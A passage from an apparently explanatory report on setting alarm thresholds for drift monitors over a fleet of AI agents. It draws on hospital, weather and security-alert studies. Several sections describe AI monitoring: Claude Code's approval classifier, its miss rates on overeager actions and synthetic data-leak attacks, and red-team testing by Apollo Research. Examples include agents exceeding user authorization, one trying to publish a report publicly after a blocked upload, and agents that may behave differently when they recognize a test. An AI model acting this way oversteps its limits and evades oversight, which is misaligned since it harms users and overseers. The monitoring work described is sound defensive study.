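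Ryu and Rhee (2008), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems Under a Resource Constraint*, objected that earlier models of security software assumed a security officer answers every alarm without delay. This is often impossible, so the models could overestimate the software's benefit. Ryu and Rhee instead chose the software's setting together with the number of alarms that officers can inspect. A firm can use the same calculation to decide whether to hire more officers.

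Even a reviewer with time to check every alarm can lower the detection rate by rejecting some real ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognize 90% of real attacks. As the share of alerts they could review rose from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate after review fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a person and a detector can gain by working together. They measured sensitivity as the number of standard deviations between a partner's average readings with and without a problem. Two partners with a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the detector's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair reaches only about 2.06, and a person who distrusts this detector makes the pair worse than the detector alone. In the experiments they review, people tended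 to give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. The calculation assumes that the two partners have independent evidence, and any overlap would reduce the benefit. An engineer who reads the full task records probably adds something to a drift detector, which receives only a series of scores.

### Models in which people remember false alarms

The person in the example was short of time but had not learned to distrust the alarm. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) presents an early model that includes such learning. People's response in the model depends on how they remember the quality of earlier alerts, and the designer weighs false alerts against lead time, the time left to act after a warning.

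In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) worked out how false alarms affect the threshold for weather warnings, starting with the fable. If running to help costs the villagers $60 in lost work and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep, the boy should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding long before false alarms were that frequent.

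Roulston and Smith therefore let the share of people who respond rise with the warning threshold w, the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. In their simplest case, this share equals w, all forecast probabilities are equally common and responding costs almost nothing. The loss that warnings prevent is then proportional to

w × (1 − w²)

The first factor is the share of people who respond, and the second is proportional to the losses that warnings cover. The product is largest at w = 1/√3, or about 58%. If everyone always responded, the best threshold would be close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be hard to justify without a cry-wolf effect.

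They then replaced w with w^λ, where λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone responds, and the usual rule applies. When responding cost 1% of the possible loss, raising the threshold cut total costs by more than half if people were mildly intolerant (λ about 0.2) and confident forecasts were common. The saving was less than 5% if people were very intolerant and confident forecasts were rare, because there were few warnings that anyone would believe. Subtle drift presents a similar difficulty, since it takes weeks of tasks to detect with high confidence.

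*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulates flood warnings when trust changes after each event. A correct warning raises trust by a fixed amount, and a false alarm or a missed flood lowers it. Low thresholds increased flood losses even when responding to a false alarm cost nothing, because people prepared less for the next flood. Trust was harder to maintain where floods were rare. Ignoring missed floods, this rule implies that if a correct warning raises trust as much as a false alarm lowers it, trust declines over time whenever fewer than half of warnings are correct.

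Turan found a similar effect in a simulation of reviewers who get tired as they approve an agent's actions. Safety was highest when the software sent only some of the actions to the reviewer, and sending more reduced safety.

### An illustrative calculation for the fleet

A simple model can combine detection delay and trust for the fleet of 200 agents. It is an illustration, and its assumptions about people are deliberately crude:

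harmful exposure = detection delay + (1 − h) × T

Exposure is the number of days that a drift continues, h is the chance that someone heeds the alarm, and T is the time from an ignored alarm until someone finds the drift another way. This example assumes that T is 30 days, that each drift raises one alarm, and that a heeded alarm ends the drift at once. It also assumes that h equals the alarm's precision, as in the experiments where people roughly matched their response rate to precision. The fleet has six real drifts a year, and the table treats them as either all large (the share of tasks flagged rises from 1% to 3%) or all subtle (it rises from 1% to 1.2%).

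| False alarms a year | Precision | Exposure, drift to 3% | Exposure, drift to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 1.0 + 29.1 = 30 days | 67.5 + 29.1 = 97 days |
| 12 | 33% | 1.2 + 20.0 = 21 days | 82.3 + 20.0 = 102 days |
| 2 | 75% | 1.3 + 7.5 = 9 days | 91.7 + 7.5 = 99 days |

For the large drift, eight more hours of detection delay shortens the exposure by three weeks. The drifted agent exceeds its instructions about 20 extra times a day, so extra cases per drift fall from about 600 to 180.

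For the subtle drift, the longer detection delay cancels the benefit of the better response, so every setting results in about 200 extra cases per drift. The delays in the table use the cautious threshold. The more accurate one would shorten all three delays for the subtle drift by about 50 days, but the exposures would still be similar, at 46 to 52 days.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* describes a similar balance in real data. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected. Longer lead times had an opposite effect of about the same size, which suggests that the US weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in exchange for longer lead times, or the reverse.

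The balance for drift holds only near 1.2%. In general, cutting the fleet's false alarms from F₁ to F₂ a year reduces exposure if

(h₂ − h₁) × T > ln(F₁/F₂) / D

where D is the evidence that a day's tasks provide. Going from 200 false alarms to two gains about 22 days of response time. The cost in detection delay is 24 days for a drift to 1.2% but only about four for a drift to 1.5%, for which exposure falls from 41 days to 23. The strict setting is therefore better for all but the smallest drifts.

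Taken literally, the formula implies that exposure to large drift is lowest when the whole fleet produces one false alarm every 65 years. Nobody could calibrate a detector that precisely, and the owner of an alarm that stayed silent for so long would have little evidence that it still worked. The calculation therefore supports a strict threshold, but not one as strict as the formula gives.

### Other assumptions about the response

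Real people may respond differently. The next table keeps the same detector and changes only h. The "mild distrust" row uses Roulston and Smith's formula with λ = 0.2, but replaces the warning threshold with precision. In the "cutoff" row, people heed 10% of alarms when precision is below 30%, and 90% otherwise. Each cell gives the exposure in days at 200, 12 and 2 false alarms a year.

| Response to alarms | Drift to 3% | Drift to 1.2% |
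|---|---|---|
| Matches precision | 30.1 / 21.2 / 8.8 | 97 / 102 / 99 |
| Mild distrust | 16.2 / 7.1 / 3.0 | 83 / 88 / 93 |
| Cutoff at 30% precision | 28.0 / 4.2 / 4.3 | 94 / 85 / 95 |
| Always 75%, whatever the precision | 8.5 / 8.7 / 8.8 | 75 / 90 / 99 |

If false alarms have no effect on the response, as in the last row, the loosest threshold gives the shortest exposure. For the large drift, the advantage is only eight hours, so an operator who wrongly assumes a cry-wolf effect adds eight hours of exposure per drift, while wrongly assuming no such effect may add three weeks. For the subtle drift, the loosest threshold shortens exposure by 24 days if false alarms have no effect, and by zero to 10 days under the other assumptions.

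The case in the last row is a serious possibility. The larger hospital study found no link between recent false alarms and response time, and Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether the cry-wolf effect exists for weather warnings. They also point out that if forecasters already use close to the best threshold, the effect would be hard to see in comparisons between regions, because losses change little near the best threshold.

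Evidence from security work also suggests that matching is too pessimistic when people have to judge every alarm. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers at a university judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant places. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Matching predicts that the second group would pass on about 14% of the real alarms to a senior analyst. They passed on 69% on average, compared with 78% in the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The second group's alarms included only seven real ones, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The second group also took 37% longer per alarm, and a median of 33% of the alarms they passed on were real, compared with 80% in the first group.

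In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while an imperfect system warned them of possible collisions. When the researchers lowered the system's threshold, which produced more false alerts, the pilots complied less, but their judgments became more accurate and they steered better. However, conflicts made up more than half of the events, so the precision of the simple yes-or-no alert fell only from 78% to 72%. Drifts are far rarer in a fleet that has six a year, so lowering its threshold can reduce precision from 75% to 3%.

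Two other assumptions affect the result. A detector that restarts after an ignored alarm will soon detect a large drift again. At 12 false alarms a year, if each alarm had an independent one-in-three chance of getting a response, it would take three alarms on average to get one, and exposure would fall from 21 days to under four. But people who dismiss one alert often dismiss its repeats, as the clinicians did with their reminders, so the real improvement would be smaller. If the drift is subtle, the next alarm would come months later.

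The 30 days also run from the alarm, as they might if the team reviewed its unanswered alarms once a month. If a customer complaint or an annual audit revealed the drift instead, an ignored alarm would not lead to earlier discovery. If an ignored drift is discovered 180 days after it began, exposure to subtle drift is 177, 147 and 114 days at the three settings when responses match precision, and the strict threshold is clearly best.

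An operator can replace these assumptions with records of the team's own responses. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as starting when the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false-positive rate or the decline in decision quality exceeds a limit the site has set. Drift alarms are rare, so response records build up slowly. If a team answered nine of 18 alarms in a year, its true response rate could be anywhere between 26% and 74%.

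### Setting a false-alarm budget

*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) recommends setting a warning threshold at which people will respond and still have enough time to act. People may disconnect a smoke alarm that goes off too easily, while one that is too insensitive warns them too late. An operator can apply this advice by deciding how many false alarms people can tolerate and calculating the threshold from that number.

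The false-alarm rate has to be stated in units that people experience, such as alarms per hour. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that warns of hazards hidden from a vehicle's cameras. A false-positive rate of 1% per time window produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving. This figure is rough because the recording of safe driving lasted only about six minutes.

Two limits determine the budget:

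- **Staff time.** If the fleet's engineer has 52 hours a year for drift alarms and each takes two hours, there is time for 26. Six will be real, which leaves room for 20 false ones.
- **Precision.** If at least a share q of alarms has to be real for people to keep responding, and n real drifts occur each year, the limit is n × (1 − q)/q. For six drifts and a precision of one half, that is six false alarms.

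The budget is the smaller number, six. Staff time alone would have allowed 20, but precision would then have been 23%, in the range where laboratory responses were clearly slower. The choice of one half as the minimum precision is a judgment, but it matches the point where trust stops declining under the simple version of Sawada and colleagues' rule.

To keep 200 agents within a total of six false alarms a year, each detector needs an average run length of 200/6, or about 33 years. The cautious threshold is then ln(33 years × 365,000 tasks a year), or 16.3. Replaying healthy history gives a more accurate threshold. No single agent has a 33-year record, but three months of data from 200 similar agents amount to 50 agent-years, in which a correctly set threshold would produce about one or two false alarms.

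The budget also has to cover alarms that are real but unimportant. If the fleet has 10 of these a year as well as six important drifts and six false alarms, only 27% of its alarms will need action. The time per alarm should be measured at the expected precision, because people may take longer over each alarm when few are real. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), the median organization also receives about 100 security alerts a day, so an engineer who also handles those may have much less than an hour a week for drift.

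### Separate treatment for subtle drift and fast harm

For subtle drift, changing the threshold within this range makes little difference if the response rate matches the alarm's precision. Ensuring that an engineer checks every result helps more. The operator can run a separate detector designed for small changes and, instead of raising alarms, add its results to a list that an engineer works through every Monday. At 12 false entries a year, exposure would be 82 days of detection delay plus an average wait of three or four days, or about 86 days instead of 102. These entries would also no longer reduce the precision of the urgent alarm.

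The list could even use the loosest threshold. Exposure would fall to about 71 days, preventing about 180 more cases a year in which an agent exceeds its instructions. The 188 additional false entries would take two hours each, or about two hours of work per case prevented. That may be worthwhile for an agent that gives medical information, but probably not for one that is slightly too generous with refunds. The calculation assumes that the engineer opens every entry, so a manager would have to reserve time for this work.

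Fast or irreversible harm can justify more false alarms, because each task between the start of drift and the alarm does more damage. For the large drift, the loosest threshold prevents about seven more cases per drift than the strictest, or 42 more a year, but it requires 198 more investigations, nearly five for each additional case prevented. If an investigation costs $200, the loosest threshold saves money when the average case does more than about $950 of damage.

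This holds only if somebody answers every alarm. If the share of alarms that staff answered matched the share that were real, the additional false alarms would lengthen the exposure by three weeks. A loose threshold therefore needs a response that does not depend on staff trusting the alarms, such as a rule that they must answer every one, or software that pauses the agent until a person has checked it.

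Few agents need such treatment. Suppose that 10 of the 200 can make irreversible payments. If each of these had an average run length of one year, together they would add 10 false alarms a year, and the other 190 agents could share a budget of two. Only 3% of the alarms about the payment agents would be real, so those alarms should go through a separate channel to avoid damaging trust in the rest.

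### When nobody knows how often drift occurs

Precision depends on how often drift occurs, as Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed for intrusions, but few operators know that rate. With 12 false alarms a year, an operator who assumes six drifts a year when there are two will expect a precision of 33% and get 14%.

Past records narrow the range only slowly. If drifts occur independently, a year with six confirmed cases is compatible with a long-run average of about 2 to 13 a year. The true number may be higher, because the records omit drifts that nobody found. The operator can calculate the exposure across the whole range to see whether the best choice changes. The table again assumes that responses match precision, and each cell gives results for 200, 12 and 2 false alarms a year.

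| Real drifts a year | Precision | Exposure in days, drift to 3% | Exposure in days, drift to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% / 14% / 50% | 31 / 27 / 16 | 97 / 108 / 107 |
| 6 | 3% / 33% / 75% | 30 / 21 / 9 | 97 / 102 / 99 |
| 13 | 6% / 52% / 87% | 29 / 16 / 5 | 96 / 97 / 96 |

For large drift, the strictest threshold is best in every row, by 14 to 24 days over the loosest. For subtle drift, it adds at most 10 days. The operator can therefore choose it without knowing the rate of drift.

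The rate of real drifts matters more when its plausible range includes a point at which people stop responding. If they stop when precision falls below 30%, 12 false alarms a year are acceptable with six real drifts but not with two. Planning for the low end of the range is safer. Allowing two false alarms a year keeps precision at 50% even with only two real drifts. Compared with allowing six false alarms, it delays detection of a large drift by about two hours and of a subtle one by about six days.

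The operator can revise the range each year as the team confirms or rejects alarms. A year without a confirmed drift would still be compatible with an average of up to three drifts a year, if the detector would have caught them.

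## Filtering, ranking and presenting alarms

A stricter threshold makes alarms more precise but delays them. An operator can instead keep a sensitive detector and check its results before they reach anyone. Software can also handle some problems by itself, and better information can help people judge the rest faster.

### A second check

The classifier that took over most approvals in Claude Code works in two steps. First, a fast filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers yes or no without reasoning. It is instructed to block when in doubt. Only flagged actions go through the slower second step, in which the same model reviews the same material with written reasoning and makes the final decision.

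Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions (where an agent went beyond what the user authorized), and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

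The reasoning step cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the actions the filter flags would be dangerous, compared with 17% of those still flagged after the reasoning step.

The false-flag rate is reliable, but the miss rate is not. Nine misses in 52 cases (17%) are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it is probably an average over repeated runs. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody later flagged. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more of those.

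In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A second check on flagged tasks can also improve the stream of scores that a drift detector monitors. At the judge error rates Dubey measured, most flags are wrong, and a tripling of bad behavior raises the share of tasks flagged only from 5.7% to 6.7%. If a second check reviewed every flagged task and cleared 95% of the wrong flags and 11% of the right ones, as Anthropic's did, the same tripling would raise the share still flagged from 0.7% to 1.7%. With the detector set to allow one false alarm a year, the detection delay would fall from 14,600 tasks to about 2,700. The second check would review only about 57 of the agent's 1,000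 daily tasks.

Rereading flagged tasks cannot, however, reveal that a cluster of correct flags arose by chance, because an accurate judge would confirm every one. The operator needs new evidence, and can get it quickly by replaying old requests to the agent in a test environment. Suppose that software replays 500 requests after each alarm and passes the alarm on only if the agent exceeds its instructions in at least 10 of them. An agent at the normal rate of 1% would reach that number about 3% of the time, and one that had drifted to 3% would reach it about 93% of the time. With the loosest threshold in the fleet example, this check would reduce the false alarms reaching the engineer from 200 a year to about six.

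Replaying requests to check each alarm has little advantage when drift is large, because a stricter threshold could also cut the false alarms from 200 to six and would add only about six hours to the detection delay. For subtle drift, the stricter threshold would add 18 days, so replay is more attractive, but it takes about 30,000 requests to distinguish a rate of 1.2% from 1% with similar reliability. Replaying that many after each of 206 alarms would add about 8% to the fleet's yearly workload. Replay also cannot reveal a change in the incoming requests, and an agent that recognizes the test may behave differently.

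### Errors that both checks share

A second check improves precision less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If each check wrongly flags a share f of harmless tasks, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share wrongly flagged by both = f² + ρ·f·(1 − f)

With f = 5% and independent errors, both checks would flag 0.25% of harmless tasks. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges' errors are correlated, with an average correlation of 0.24 between different models and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them. Those correlations would raise the share of harmless tasks flagged by both checks to 1.4% and about 2%, respectively, which is roughly six to eight times the share with independent errors.

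Adding more judges does not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families answered questions about how sentences relate to each other, and together gave about as much information as two independent votes. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

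An operator may save money by consulting a second judge only when a cheap judge is unsure, but this leaves the cheap judge's confident errors unchecked. A second judge would usually miss those errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that other judges repeated the cheap judge's errors most often where it was most confident, at rates of 81% to 93% on the main test sets.

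Anthropic's two steps use the same model and input. The classifier does not receive the results of the agent's tool calls, because hostile text in them could influence its decision. If an agent cancels a job that the user never identified, neither step can determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up, and more reasoning about the same input does not supply the missing information.

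Extra information can help a classifier catch more attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had held back for the second test, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

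A program that compares each refund with the shop's rules is usually a better second check on a drift alarm than another judge reading the same record. If no such program is possible, the next best choice is a judge from another developer with access to records that the first judge lacked.

### Automatic first responses

Some problems don't need a person's attention immediately. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do.

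When an agent can retry after a block, a false alarm sets it back one step and doesn't affect the user. But retries also give a dangerous action more than one chance to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Claude Code therefore returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. With a false-flag rate of 0.4%, three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but an agent that repeats a harmless action in slightly different words may well trigger the same false block again.

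Software can also undo part of a task and run it again. Dubey tested this on 55 runs that had ended in a wrong result. The software returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there, sometimes with a hint. Dubey averaged the results over three repeats.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| No hint (plain resampling) | 16% |
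| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

With plain resampling, 16% of runs recovered by luck, so a hint gets credit only for recoveries above that rate. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only naming the failed check had an advantage that chance does not easily explain. Giving the agent the answer did not help further. Of the 55 hints with values, 26 contained the correct total, yet fewer runs recovered than when the agent was told only which check had failed.

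Across all 120 test runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It did not spoil any correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. A statistical monitor with a 17% false-alarm rate would have triggered retries of many correct runs.

In a further 25 live runs in which Dubey introduced failures, retrying fixed four of the five cases where the agent had switched to a different goal, but none of the other kinds of failure. If a tool is broken, for example, a retry gives the agent the same broken result. The useful response to these other failures was to stop early. An agent caught in a loop stopped after 10 steps instead of 30, and the case went to a person.

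Automatic repair can also hide drift. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, and reruns recover 45% of the failures before anyone receives the results. A detector that scores only final results would record a rise from 0.55% to 1.65%, and its detection delay would grow from 973 tasks to about 1,800. If reruns recovered every failure, the detector would record no change. Customers would still get good results at first, but the agent would depend more and more on repairs, and the operator would find out only when the repairs stopped working.

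The solution is to score the agent's first attempt as well as the final result, and to track the number of blocks, retries and rollbacks as a separate score. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one blocked action. A lasting rise in that share would be worth investigating even if every session ended well.

### Severity levels and grouping

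Some alarms that still need a person can wait. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* that teams send performance problems to automated investigation, changes in behavior to human review, and security problems straight to whoever can act on them. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads teams to ignore real problems, but it cites no trial of this routing.

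It is better to sort drift alarms by how fast and how permanent the harm would be than by the type of measurement. In the fleet, an alarm about an agent that makes irreversible payments could page an engineer at any hour, while alarms about other large drifts could wait until working hours.

People respond faster to alarms with higher priority levels. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, recorded alarms in intensive-care units in Istanbul. Before any change in practice, nurses in one unit took an average of 13 seconds to respond to critical red alarms, 36 for yellow and 43 for low-priority white ones. The Swedish emergency departments showed a similar pattern. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the label, since a nurse may also know from the patient's condition that an alarm is serious. The highest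 level must stay rare. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarms in process plants, suggests that about 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

Grouping reduces the number of alarms when many have one cause. For example, a model update that makes 50 agents drift can set off 50 alarms for one problem. Software can combine alarms that start at about the same time and share a model version, judge, instructions or tool, and attach a list of the affected agents. The operator should then count the group as one alarm when calculating precision, because the engineer investigates it once.

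A group may include an unrelated problem. One of the 50 agents may have drifted because of a faulty tool, and reverting the model update will not help it. The alarm should therefore stay open until every listed agent's scores have returned to normal.

An alarm can also show how strong the evidence is. In the fleet, it could turn yellow at the threshold that produces 200 false alarms a year and red at the one that produces two, so only about one false alarm in 100 would ever turn red. An engineer with other work could wait for the alarm to go from yellow to red, which would take about eight hours for a large drift and 24 days for a subtle one.

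The evidence for graded alarms is mixed. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested "likelihood alarm displays" on people doing two tasks at once. The displays could help them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But in the cockpit experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, three-level alerts were no better than two-level ones.

### What to put in an alarm

A drift alarm that reads "threshold exceeded" is as uninformative as the text messages that the nurses in Philadelphia received. For the refund shop, a more useful message might contain the following:

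| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | 15 of the last 500 tasks exceeded instructions; the normal number is five |
| When it began | Probably Monday morning |
| Evidence | Links to the 15 tasks, 13 of which quote the same new sentence |
| Recent changes | Refund policy edited on Monday at 9:40 |
| Proposed action | Restore the previous policy text |
| Cost of waiting | About five extra excessive refunds a day |

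Checking the list of recent changes is often the quickest way to find the cause of an alarm. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) cites an estimate from Google's engineers that changes in a running system cause about 70% of outages. AWS recommends displaying anomalies alongside updates to models and settings.

McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, tested the effect of giving nurses better information about alarms without reducing the number of alarms. Sixteen nurses each looked after five simulated patients in a full-scale copy of a hospital ward. In each 90-minute session, a nurse's patients had 30 device alarms, three of them important. Every nurse worked one session with only the bedside alarms and one with a smartwatch that vibrated and displayed the patient, the room, the alarm and the current vital signs.

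With the watch, the median time from an important alarm to the nurse's arrival fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3, even though precision was only 10%. This suggests that people can cope with many false alarms if they can dismiss each one at a glance. But the watch also alerted nurses who were out of earshot, and the experiment did not separate this benefit from that of the added information. The lead author worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors, and the study lasted only three hours per nurse.

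Judging an agent's behavior usually takes longer than checking a heart rate. Software can help by collecting the flagged tasks and looking for a common cause before a person reviews them. Congdon built a prototype in which an agent writes a plan for monitoring a piece of software, an ordinary program carries out the plan, and an agent investigates whatever the program flags before calling a human. Congdon reports that this gave cleaner results, at lower cost, than having an agent do all the monitoring, but gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the investigating agent dismissed a real problem.

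A proposed explanation can also mislead, since people sometimes accept an agent's wrong answer because its steps look reasonable. If the alarm message attributes the drift to Monday's policy edit, the engineer should check that the flagged tasks mention the edited policy. Replaying a few of them with the old policy text would test the explanation directly.

### Alarm limits in factories and software companies

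Process plants have had numerical targets for alarms since the 1990s. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based equipment users' association, rates an average of less than one alarm per 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator in steady operation, and more than one per minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, use similar figures and set the most an operator can manage at about two alarms per 10 minutes. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as 10 or more alarms in 10 minutes.

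These numbers come mainly from plant surveys, operating experience and agreement among specialists. No controlled trial established that operators start to perform badly when alarms exceed these limits. The targets are also based on operators dealing with each alarm in minutes. An engineer who received one drift alarm every 10 minutes would get 48 in an eight-hour day, and investigating them at two hours each would take 96 hours.

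For drift, the definition of an alarm in these standards is more useful than the rate. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm indicates an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so even an accurate message is not an alarm if it requires no response. By this definition, the expected rise in exceptions during the shop's holiday sale belongs in a report rather than an alarm.

Software companies often set limits on harm instead. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) starts from an "error budget", the share of requests that a service may get wrong over a period such as 30 days. The burn rate is the speed at which errors use up the budget:

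burn rate = current error share / permitted error share

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Google suggests these starting values:

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Call someone now |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Call someone now |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

An alert goes off only if the burn rate is above the limit in both windows. The long window prevents alerts about brief disturbances, and the short one ends the alert soon after the problem stops. Google based the settings on arithmetic and its engineers' experience. It offers them as a starting point and reports no controlled comparison.

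Suppose the operator of a fleet agent allows it to exceed its instructions in 2% of tasks. A drift from 1% to 3% has a burn rate of 1.5, which is too low to trigger a call to anyone. The three-day average would pass 2% after about a day and a half and open a ticket. CUSUM with the cautious threshold would detect the same drift in about a day. A drift to 1.2% would never cause a budget-based alert, because it stays within the 2% budget.

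The operator may want a burn-rate alert, which fires when harm exceeds an agreed limit, rather than a drift alarm, which fires when behavior changes. A burn-rate alert needs no baseline, and everyone who receives it knows why it matters. But it gives no warning of a lasting change that has not yet caused much harm, and it works only if the judge's false flags do not use up the budget. The judge that Dubey measured would flag 5.7% of a healthy agent's tasks, so the alert would be on permanently.

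### What happened when hospitals reduced alarms

Hospitals have repeatedly reduced the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, describes a study in which widening the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43%. The review reports no loss of patient safety, but a single before-and-after comparison would probably miss a rare harm.

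Fewer alarms do not automatically lead to faster or more frequent responses. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-service are Insufficient*, changed monitor settings and trained nurses in one intensive-care unit. Alarms fell by about 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but alarm fatigue did not improve. The conference study in which alarms fell by about 70% found no faster response.

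*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a more favorable result from an intensive-care unit in Iran, where researchers observed nurses for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a series of workshops. False alarms fell from 552 to 255. The share of alarms that were real rose from 20% to 51%, and the share that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%. If false alarms teach nurses to distrust alarms, response rates should rise as precision improves. They did, though by less than precision.

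The result is harder to interpret because there was no control group and the nurses had just attended workshops about alarms. Real alarms also nearly doubled, from 142 to 267, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the new settings may have detected more. Effective responses rose from 39% to 47% of all alarms, but fell in number from 270 to 245.

Topçu and colleagues placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in one unit for 15 days, and response times fell by 15% to 23%. They included control units but did not assign units at random. In the control units, the average response time to yellow alarms was 56.5 seconds on both days of observation, with an identical spread, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

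In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) introduced software that helps nurses adjust alarm limits to each patient. The share of nurses who said that urgent alarms went unanswered fell from 44% before the change to 25% afterwards. This is encouraging, but nurses' impressions may have changed more than their responses to alarms.

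Very few studies measure whether patients do better. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne. The alarms alert staff when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Each ward began with its usual number of alarms and switched to fewer or none at a randomly chosen time.

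Before the trial, hospital representatives decided that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days. The researchers then tested whether the increase in falls could be that large.

| Change | Estimated increase in falls per 1,000 patient-days | Largest increase not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 |

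Using fewer alarms barely met the standard, because the limit was just below 2.00 before rounding. Removing all alarms did not meet it, although the trial found no clear increase in falls. Wards also followed their instructions loosely, which would have made any real effect harder to detect. Those assigned to use fewer alarms stayed within the target range in 22 of 45 monthly measurements. Patients slept better on wards that had removed the alarms.

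*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and similarly concluded that some measures reduce noise or alarms, but that it remains uncertain how they affect patient safety and how long the reductions last. In one noise-management program, part of the initial improvement had faded by a later assessment.

The trial in Melbourne covered 157,037 patient-days and still did not establish whether removing the alarms was safe. An operator with six drifts a year cannot directly measure how a new alarm design affects harm. A more practical measure is whether people respond to the alarms and make the right decision.

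### Measuring whether people heed alarms

The basis is a log that should record, for each alarm, when it fired, when someone opened the evidence, the first action taken, and a verdict of false, real but unimportant, or real and in need of action. Recording when someone clicked "acknowledge" is not enough, since a click may only silence the alarm. Every few months, a second person should review a sample of dismissed alarms, because a team that distrusts its alarms may mark real drift as a false alarm.

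The median response time can hide the dangerous cases, as it did on the general ward in Philadelphia, where the increase came from the slowest responses. The operator should report the share of alarms answered within a fixed time, such as one working day, and count unanswered alarms as failures. Leaving them out would make response times appear to improve when people start ignoring the hardest alarms.

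Real drifts are too rare to show quickly whether the team is alert, so the operator can plant artificial ones. Airports test security staff this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic's tester study used the same idea, with one dangerous command per session.

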